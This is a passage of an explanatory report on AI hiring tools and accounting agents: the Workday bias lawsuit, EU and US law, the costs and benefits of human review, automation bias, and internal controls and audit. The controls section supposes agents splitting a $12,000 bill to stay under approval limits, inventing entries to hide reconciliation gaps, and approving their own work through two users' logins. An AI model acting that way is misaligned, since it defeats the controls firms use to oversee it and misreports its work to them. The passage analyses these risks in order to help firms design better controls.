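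Workday offers three AI features to recruiters. Candidate Skills Match picks out the skills in a job posting and an application, and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. These tools produce scores and lists and don't take a series of actions, so they are not AI agents in the way Gusto's Cofounder is. But an agent could easily use their output, and some of the agents in ADP's marketplace already find and contact candidates.

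Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested three language models for bias. The researchers put different names on more than 500 real resumes and had the models rank them against more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. These were older models, and the researchers did not test any vendor's product, which might hide names before scoring. Still, the result shows that employers can't assume a model will ignore names.

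AI can also help applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment in which 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI agent only gathered information, and human recruiters judged every interview and decided whom to hire. Interviews by the AI agent led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job after 30 days.

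### Mobley v. Workday

Workday is the defendant in a major American lawsuit over AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The main claim is disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Mobley does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

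Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination laws apply to employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for it, not an AI agent. Appeals courts elsewhere have held that an outside company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands over a task that employers traditionally do, such as hiring. Mobley alleges that Workday's customers let its tools reject some applicants and advance others. If so, Workday was their agent and can itself be liable.

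Lin used two examples to show where this liability begins and why it is needed. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its software played no part in the decision. But if a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, employers who used it unknowingly would not have intended to discriminate. Unless the law covered the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

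Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would make a valid claim, and did not rule on whether Workday's tools discriminate. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants may sue Workday as its customers' agent |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim as a group, for now |
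| May 2026 | Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law may proceed, as may one about signs of illness |

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin responded to Workday's statement that it does not recommend applicants by pointing to the match labels and to Workday's website, which advertises AI-driven "job recommendations". She wrote that the software can take part in the decision even if it can't reject anyone without an employer's involvement.

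The claim about illness in the June 2026 ruling resembles the welder's case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that one plaintiff alleges the tools can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. HR Dive reports that she has asthma and survived cancer. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) mentions gaps in employment history as another possible sign. If the allegation is right, medical leave that one employer recorded correctly could still count against a worker at the next.

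Workday is now trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two filings of November 10, which Lin will consider on March 9, 2027. In one, Workday asks her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. In the other, it opposes nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. HR Dive reports that Workday also argued in January 2026 that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as two appeals courts have held. Lin took the opposite view in 2024, and the age claim is still pending.

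### What a hundred rejections can prove

Mobley's record is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of 100 applications had the average chance of an offer, about 7.6%, the chance of getting none would be roughly one in 2,700. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, about 375 would get no offers by chance alone. People who apply for 100 jobs are also more likely than others to have been rejected repeatedly, because successful applicants stop applying. The pattern was enough for a judge to let the case continue, but it can't show that the software caused the rejections.

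Workday's best counter-evidence has a similar weakness. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applications to both groups ended the same way, in rejection or silence. But people joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so most of their applications would have ended this way with or without AI.

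A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants reached an interview at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. Nobody has published one. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained did not include it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its own bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn the results.

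### Why workers can't find the error

The welder has a better chance than most of finding the mistake, because the written warning arrives in October and somebody who remembers two dialysis days might count the absences and object. The payslip wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the day is unpaid under either code. If Wexley had no points system and the manager just glanced at absence totals when choosing a new team leader, the welder would get no letter to dispute.

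No general federal law gives employees of private American companies the right to see their own personnel files, though some states, including California and Illinois, do. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets workers ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds. Both rights help only if the worker suspects a problem and asks. Even then, a welder who got the file might see only "personal absence, October 6", without the text message that would prove the entry wrong.

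Job applicants know much less, and those who are rejected usually can't tell whether software scored their application, what score it gave or whether anyone read it. To belong to the group bringing age claims in the Mobley case, people must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. That may be true, but the applicants never had access to the evidence. Workday's customers hold the applicant data, and Beeler ruled that Workday has no legal right to demand it from them. When the plaintiffs asked customers for the data, some told them to get it from Workday.

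### What the person who decides can see

Vendors and employers defend these tools by saying that the software is fast, treats everyone consistently, and leaves the final decision to a person. Workday told Reuters that its tools assess only qualifications, that it tests them rigorously, and that they make no hiring decisions.

Screening software saves recruiters time. Suppose Wexley gets 300 applications for one job. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 25 hours. If software labels 40 of them strong, the recruiter can read those in under three and a half hours and hire one of the applicants. A person chose whom to hire, but nobody read the other 260 applications. Without the software, a busy recruiter might have read only the first 40 to arrive, which is not much fairer.

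A tool that gives the same resume the same score every time is easier to test for bias than a recruiter, because a researcher can change only the name and see whether the score changes. But if hundreds of employers use the same biased tool, an applicant may face that bias at all of them, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms applicants at only one firm.

The argument that a person makes the decision depends on what that person sees. Wexley's manager saw a points total and a warning. To notice the mistake, the manager would have needed to see the welder's text messages and know that HR had approved some leave. Similarly, a recruiter who sees only the label "low" can't tell whether the applicant lacks a skill or described it in different words.

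In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. People who had no AI advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. People whose advice came from a simulated AI that favored one race also favored that race, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not choosing their own future colleagues, so real recruiters may take more care. But the experiment suggests that a person who makes the final decision often passes on the AI's bias.

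An employer can test its process by checking whether a manager could have found the error from the screen where the decision is made. At Wexley, a manager could not have found it, but could do so if the screen showed each absence with the employee's message beside it and the words "HR has approved some leave".

### European law

The European Union's AI Act treats AI for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. It does the same for AI used to decide on promotion and dismissal, to assign tasks based on behavior or personal traits, and to monitor or rate workers. Employers that use high-risk systems will have to tell staff before using them at work and assign competent people to oversee them.

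These rules do not apply to employment tools yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The Act also has an exception for systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify its limits. According to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026), a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even when a person makes the final one. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that the Commission presumes shift-scheduling algorithms to be high-risk, which may surprise employers who consider them administrative.

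Even in Europe, the rules might not cover the welder's case. The agent only assigned a code to each absence, which looks like a narrow task. The attendance rule caused the harm, but people wrote every step of it, so it probably doesn't count as AI. A regulator could reasonably argue that coding absences materially influences discipline wherever points lead to warnings. The final guidelines should include an example like this one.

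Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but an employer relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could extend to hiring scores.

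European data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Wexley's manager had the authority but not the data, so the same final warning in Europe might still count as an automated decision, even with the manager's signature.

### American law

In the United States, ordinary employment law applies whether a person or a program made the mistake, but the federal government has become less willing to enforce part of it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. The agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.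 Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims.

Several states and cities have added rules of their own.

| Place | What the rule does | Would it cover the welder's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, from October 2026 | Stops employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims | Only if the warning was discriminatory |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Bars AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, discipline or dismissal, and requires notice to workers | Perhaps, if the errors fall on a protected group |
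| California, from October 2025 | Treats a company that does an employer's traditional work through automated tools as the employer's agent | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| New York City, from 2023 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools, and notice to candidates | No |

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any state. The provision may change less than that description suggests, because federal courts already hold that employers can't escape liability by outsourcing hiring. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for violations it finds. A state comptroller's audit in December 2025 checked 32 companies the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

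The welder's best claim is still under the FMLA, a 1993 law that gives workers two years to sue, or three if the employer broke it willfully. That period starts when the violation occurs, even if the welder hasn't yet learned how the agent coded October 6.

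## When people stop checking an agent's work

Most of the agents described so far rely on a person to approve what they prepare, as the manager did by signing the welder's final warning. That person's time costs money, and as agents make fewer mistakes, each hour of checking finds fewer of them. Firms will eventually ask whether they can stop checking. The answer depends on how much harm a missed mistake does, who is harmed, and how many mistakes reviewers catch.

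### What a review is worth

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its items wrong. Later controls, such as reconciliation or a supplier's complaint, catch a share *d* of those errors before they cost anything, so a share e × (1 − d) of all items has an error that gets through. If each of these errors costs the firm *L*, an item that nobody reviews costs it e × (1 − d) × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share *q* of the remaining errors therefore saves q × e × (1 − d) × L per item. If one review costs *r*, reviewing pays only when

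q × e × (1 − d) × L > r

The figures in these two cases are assumptions.

| | Coding an invoice | Paying a new bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share that later controls catch (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Loss per uncaught error (L) | $50 | $40,000 |
| Share of the rest that a reviewer catches (q) | 70% | 50% |
| What a review saves | $0.14 | $18 |
| What a review costs (r) | $1 | $5 |

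At $30 an hour, $1 buys two minutes of a clerk's time and $5 buys ten, enough to phone the supplier. If Wexley's agent codes 600 items a month, reviewing them all costs $600 and prevents about $84 of losses. The reviews would pay for themselves only if the agent got more than 14% of the items wrong. Reviewing new bank accounts saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches only one error in seven. Wexley could reasonably stop reviewing the coding and keep reviewing new bank accounts, although the agent makes 20 times as many mistakes in coding.

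The formula treats items as separate, but one wrong entry can become the precedent for later ones, as with the forklift loan. Suppose the agent gets 10% of first payments to new payees wrong, later controls catch half of these errors, and each error they miss leads to 12 wrong entries that cost $50 each to correct. Reviewing a first payment then saves an average of $21 (70% × 10% × 50% × $600). Wexley could stop checking payments to familiar payees and still check the first payment to each new one.

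A quick check can also be worth the time when a thorough one isn't. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checks drafts by another AI against companies' financial statements. Its instructions assign three minutes to each line it looks up and ten hours to each error it misses. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught them all, so one lookup saves time on average once about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. The test involved no human reviewers, though a bookkeeper who glances at the payee and the amount probably also gains most from the first few seconds.

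### Losses that fall on other people

L counts only the firm's losses, so the formula gives too little weight to harm to staff and suppliers. In the earlier example, Wexley's agent miscoded 15 of 1,000 absences, all of them protected leave. Suppose no later control catches these errors and each costs Wexley $50 on average, because few workers sue. If a reviewer would catch 70% of them, a review saves Wexley an average of $0.53 per absence, which is less than the $1 it costs. Now suppose each error also does $500 of harm to the worker. A review then prevents an average of $5.78 in combined losses per absence, so Wexley should check every one.

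Some errors even make L negative. If an agent sets the overtime rate too low or disputes a supplier's correct price, the firm gains until somebody complains. A firm that followed the formula strictly would never pay to find these errors, so either the firm must choose to add the worker's or supplier's loss to L, or the law must add it through penalties.

### What accountants do when the software is unsure

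The best field evidence on how accountants check AI comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use one company's AI accounting software. The survey covered three consecutive workweeks, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, and accountants who used AI reported 21% more billable hours.

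According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, and the heaviest users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. They closed the books 7.5 days sooner, roughly two weeks after the end of the month instead of three. Their ledgers used 12% more accounts.

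These results are correlations, because firms in the study chose to use AI, and well-run firms may both adopt it early and close their books quickly. Nearly all the surveyed accountants already used the partner company's software, so they aren't typical of the profession. The measures also don't show that the books were right. An agent that records rent as repairs can use as many accounts as a careful bookkeeper, and a firm can close its books sooner by checking less.

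Choi and Xie planned a randomized experiment to deal with the first problem. Their registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), lists 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. In a pilot, the accountants with AI assigned transactions to accounts faster and more accurately. That is good evidence that AI helps with this one task, but the 7.5 days and the 55% are still only correlations.

The software gives each suggestion a confidence score, and experience seems to affect how people respond to it. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software flagged them as uncertain. The researchers, quoted in CFO Dive, are more cautious, saying that newer staff may trust a suggestion despite a low score or may make too little use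 of the AI. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants overall tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions.

People evidently don't check for errors even when they worry about them, since 62% of the accountants in the survey were concerned about mistakes by AI. Senior accountants probably learned to spot wrong codes by entering thousands of codes themselves. Juniors who only approve an agent's codes will get less of that practice, so they may be less able to catch its errors later.

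### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI more also corrected fewer. Corrections take extra effort in accounting software too, where approving a bill takes one click but correcting it may mean choosing another account and emailing the warehouse.

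Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, ran the test closest to back-office work. They gave 813 HR and finance managers 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. Some managers read that an AI tool had written the drafts, some that an employee had, and some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had. Managers in the AI tool group caught about 41% of the errors, excluding about 100 managers who submitted nothing, and about 30% of what they flagged was not an error. The time limit was tight and the paper is a preliminary draft, but 41% is well below the 70% assumed above for invoice coding. At 41%, a review of a new bank account is worth about $15, so it still pays.

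On average, managers did equally well regardless of who they thought had written the drafts, which counts against a strong automation bias. But among the roughly 23% whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts, those who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored 16% lower on accuracy than those who thought a tool had. They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. The study's registered design (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) did not balance the groups on this point, so the finding needs to be replicated. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* quotes a manager at a firm where people ask why "Kevin", its AI agent, made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is responsible for each agent's work.

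Bias is much stronger in some other settings. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating attached. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, as it seems to in accounting, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

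In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in only about 7% of 560 assessments. The rate may be low partly because they made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. A firm could ask reviewers to do the same for a new supplier, but doing it for every invoice would use up most of the time an agent saves.

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on what they see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. AI-written explanations made them faster but worse at spotting wrong answers, while relevant passages from the source offered a better compromise between speed and accuracy. This suggests that Wexley's approval screen should show the invoice and the delivery note before the agent's reasons for paying.

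### Errors too rare to notice

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote did not help, because most students tended to miss the same cells. Students sorting cells are a loose comparison for accountants, but errors in the bank account example are a hundred times rarer than the cancerous cells were.

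If the same effect holds in accounts payable, q falls as e falls. Suppose a better agent halves the error rate on new bank accounts to 0.05%, and reviewers, who now almost never see an error, catch only 25% of errors instead of 50%. A review is then worth $4.50, a quarter of its earlier value and less than the $5 it costs. The firm would conclude that it can stop reviewing, partly because its reviewers have become less likely to catch errors.

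*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, offers some evidence that this happens. Approval rates rose for 65% of the reviewers whose rates changed by at least five percentage points over time. Better agents could also raise approval rates, but the reviewers' comments suggest that they were putting in less effort too. The study is observational, so it can't establish the cause.

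Too many approval requests make people less likely to check an agent's work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about coding agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A payroll approval request that reads "update record 4471" has the same fault, and "send the operator's wages to a new account from November 15" would be much harder to approve without checking.

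Anthropic found that experienced programmers turn on automatic approval more often, but its figures include only people who changed the setting. Someone who clicks "approve" 300 times without reading gives the agent the same freedom. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also notes that an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest when approvals are only a formality.

### Reviewing less and catching more

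*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes the usual alternative to having a person check all of an agent's work or none of it, in which the agent acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends this for invoices, so that clerks can concentrate on the hard ones. Its author works with PredictAP, which sells software that handles invoices this way.

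Suppose Wexley's bookkeeper has ten hours a month to check 600 entries, 12 of them wrong. If the bookkeeper spends one minute on each entry and catches 30% of the errors, that finds 3.6 of them. The bookkeeper could instead spend five minutes on each of the 90 entries the agent is least sure of, plus 30 chosen at random from the other 510. If a five-minute check catches 70% of errors and half the errors are among the 90, the bookkeeper finds about 4.4. If the errors are spread evenly, the bookkeeper finds only 1.7. Under these assumptions, selective review finds more errors only if the 90 uncertain entries contain more than about 39% of them.

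Agents' confidence scores often fail that kind of test. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent questions to people when the AI's confidence was low. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. The model was GPT-5-mini and the people were not specialists, so a newer model and a trained accountant might do better. But even systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For Wexley's 600 entries, that would be about 235 or 178 reviews a month.

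A confidence score that is too low does less damage than one that is too high. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), software that read financial statements reported an average confidence of 0.78, although nearly everything it extracted was right. A firm using it would waste some time checking correct items. A wrong entry with a high score is more dangerous, as with the forklift payment after the agent has seen it several times.

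That is why somebody must also check some of the entries the agent made with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-benefit payments. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases brings 25. With perfect detection, the numbers are 21 and 27. The mixed approach depends less on how well the AI detects errors, but a flagged case still gets no second look if the first reviewer handles it badly. Junior staff who accept the AI's suggestions would therefore be a poor choice to review flagged cases.

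A small random sample is easy to misread. In the Wexley example, six errors remain among the 510 confident entries, and a sample of 30 contains none of them in about 70% of months. The bookkeeper should judge several months of samples together and treat any error as a reason to search for others like it. Finding one forklift payment could lead to fixing all 12. Sampling also lets Wexley track the agent's error rate, e. If Wexley stopped reviewing entirely and a vendor's update raised e from 2% to 15%, reviewing every entry would be worthwhile again, but Wexley would not know.

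Sampling is the wrong way to check new bank accounts, because one missed error could cost $40,000. If Wexley has 40 such changes a year, checking them all costs $200. Keeping reviewers alert is harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating them between tasks and choosing people with the right expertise who gain nothing from an approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds a direct test in which the firm plants wrong proposals among the real ones and blocks them before they take effect. Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare cases when their practice items included more such cases, so planted errors may also make reviewers more careful.

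Suppose Wexley plants 20 false account changes in a year and its staff approve 12. Its estimate of q is then 40%, and each review is worth about $14. If they approve 19, each review is worth $1.80, and under the formula Wexley should stop reviewing changes. But each unreviewed change still has an expected loss of $36, so Wexley would do better to replace the approval click with a phone call to the supplier.

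## Internal controls, audit and liability when an agent does the work

Many internal controls, the procedures a firm uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud, rely on a second person who has different information. For example, phoning a supplier can catch a false bank account that a reviewer would approve, because the supplier knows its own account details and the agent and reviewer don't. When one agent does several people's jobs, the firm can still follow the procedure without a second person checking the work.

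### Controls designed for people

Accountants try to have different people approve a transaction, record it, handle the money and reconcile the records. At Wexley, a clerk enters bills, the finance manager approves them, and the bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement. Wexley also uses approval limits, access rights and logs, and each of these controls depends on assumptions about the worker.

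| Control | How Wexley uses it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The clerk enters a bill and the manager approves it | Two people rarely agree to cheat or make the same mistake |
| Approval limit | The clerk alone may approve bills up to $5,000 | One person approves only so many bills a day |
| Access rights | The HR coordinator can edit bank details but not release wages | People open only the records their job needs |
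| Log | The program records which login made each change | The login's owner made the change and can explain it |

Separation of duties fails if one agent does all the jobs. Suppose it wrongly accepts a steel supplier's price of $41 per upright because of an email announcing an increase. When it approves the bill for 100 uprights, it reads the same email and accepts the price again. When it reconciles the account, the ledger and the bank both show $4,100, so it finds no difference. If it did find one, it might invent an entry to remove it.

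Separating an agent's duties still matters, even though the agent has no use for stolen money. Whoever writes its instructions might want the money, and so might an outsider who sends it a misleading invoice. Without that separation, either would have to deceive only one program, where they once had to deceive two or three people.

Per-bill approval limits depend on people being slow. A clerk who approves 20 bills a day under a $5,000 limit can commit at most $100,000 a day, and somebody would probably notice long before the total got that high. An agent could approve 2,000 bills overnight, which raises the maximum to $10 million, more than Wexley has in the bank. An agent told to get the supplier paid today might also split a $12,000 bill into three payments of $4,000. A clerk would know that splitting the bill was against the rules. Wexley should therefore limit the total that an agent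 can approve per day and per supplier, as well as the size of each bill.

Access rights have the same weakness. Wexley's HR coordinator can open all 200 employees' files but might open only ten in a week. An agent using the coordinator's login could read every file in a minute or two.

### One agent behind two logins

A general-purpose agent usually works through the login of the employee who connects it. Suppose Wexley's clerk and finance manager both connect the same agent. The clerk asks it to enter the week's bills, and the manager asks it to go through the approval queue and accept whatever looks right. Neither employee has broken a rule, but the same model has entered and approved the bills. The accounting program records two users, so its rule against approving one's own bills doesn't trigger.

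If the agent changes a bank account while the HR coordinator is at lunch, the log records the change under the coordinator's name. The coordinator can't explain it, and an investigator may take that as a sign of guilt.

Workday's delegate mode records both the agent and the user in its audit log, so the log shows when an agent acted on a user's behalf. To prevent agents from both entering and approving a bill, the program would also have to reject an agent's approval of any bill that an agent had entered, regardless of whose login it used.

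### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of errors get past both. If the two are copies of one model with the same instructions and documents, the second will tend to miss the same errors as the first, and nearly 10% may get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *c*, the share that both miss is

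m² + c × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, that comes to 1% + 9% × c. The last column shows what happens to 200 errors in a year.

| Correlation (c) | Errors both checkers miss | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

Errors by copies of one model are less than perfectly correlated because the model's answers vary from run to run. A second copy can therefore catch a random slip. In one case, several agents outvoted one that had added up a column of a contract wrongly. A second copy helps much less with mistakes that come from the documents or the instructions, such as treating a lender called Harbor Equipment Finance as a rental company.

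People also share blind spots, as the students sorting blood cells did. Even a careful manager is a poor second checker if they read only the agent's explanation before approving a payment.

A firm can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors. Suppose Wexley plants 200 false items and each checker misses 20, of which 14 are the same. Then 7% get past both, and the correlation is about 0.67. The second checker catches 90% of the false items when tested alone, but only six of the 20 that the first missed, or 30%. That 30% is the figure to use when deciding whether the second check is worth its cost.

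Checking the agent's work with a model from another company should reduce the overlap in mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still share some. A checker with different information is usually better than one with a different model. For example, the warehouse's count of the uprights and the lender's statement of the forklift loan don't depend on how anyone reads the invoice.

### What listed companies must show

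After accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under Section 404, a listed company's managers must annually assess its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep its published accounts reliable. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Managers can't call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go undetected. Another section requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify the company's reports.

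Auditors test a control differently depending on who performs it. If a manager approves every new supplier, the auditor might pick 25 approvals from the year and ask for evidence that the manager checked each one. If the manager skipped 5% of the checks, there is about a 28% chance that the sample would include none of the skipped ones. If a fixed program performs the control, the auditor can often test it once and rely on that test in later years, provided nobody has changed the program.

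Agents don't fit either method well. An agent may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, so one test isn't enough. The vendor may also replace the model during the year, so a year's sample may combine the work of two different models. If an update on September 1 raises an agent's error rate to 10%, only about eight of the auditor's 25 items will come from after the update, and there is a 43% chance that none of the eight contains an error. The auditor would need a separate sample for each version, which requires a record of when the version changed.

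### What COSO and the PCAOB say about AI

Most listed American companies assess their controls against a 2013 framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to eight uses of AI, including agents that carry out multi-step work. It is advice, not a new standard. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such supporting guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks.

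COSO's most useful point is that managers can be relying on AI even when a person approves every entry. If an AI matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output, COSO counts this as reliance on the AI. It doesn't count as reliance if somebody redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample. When managers do rely on the AI, the company needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control over its accounts, including a record of the instructions, settings and model version.

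COSO also advises companies to separate the people who configure an AI from those who approve its output. This extends separation of duties to configuration, since the person who sets the agent's instructions can influence every entry it makes. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner, and that companies first ask whether simpler automation would do the job more reliably.

One of its examples is a reconciliation agent that posts entries by itself when its confidence is above a tested threshold and no company policy prohibits it. More than one person must approve a change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of the posted entries. The design depends heavily on the confidence score, which can be high even for a repeated mistake such as the forklift entries.

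COSO wants companies to reassess risk before a model change, including one made by a vendor, affects their work. A customer can't do that if the vendor updates the agent for everyone at once without notice. COSO also lists comparing models among its methods, but it doesn't give a number for how independent two models must be before one can check the other.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, has said much less. In 2024 it updated its standards on using technology to analyze data, but the amendments were not meant to address AI specifically (Federal Register, 2024). In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and audit firms needed clear guidance. A month later, acting chair George Botic praised AI for helping to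 test whole sets of transactions but warned that it could erode the qualities that make a good auditor, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025).

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) asked the public what it should work on after Demetrios Logothetis became its chair in early 2026, according to CalCPA, a society of California accountants. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of replies that put AI at or near the top of the list. CalCPA adds that older standards still govern most use of AI in audits.

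Much of this discussion concerns auditors' own use of AI. The clearest official comment on how auditors should test a client's agent came from a conference in December 2025. CAQ (2025), an organization that represents auditors of listed companies, reports that speakers reminded auditors to document how a model is designed and stressed that people must still oversee controls that use AI. Neither point covers how many of an agent's entries an auditor should test.

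### Firms outside the rules

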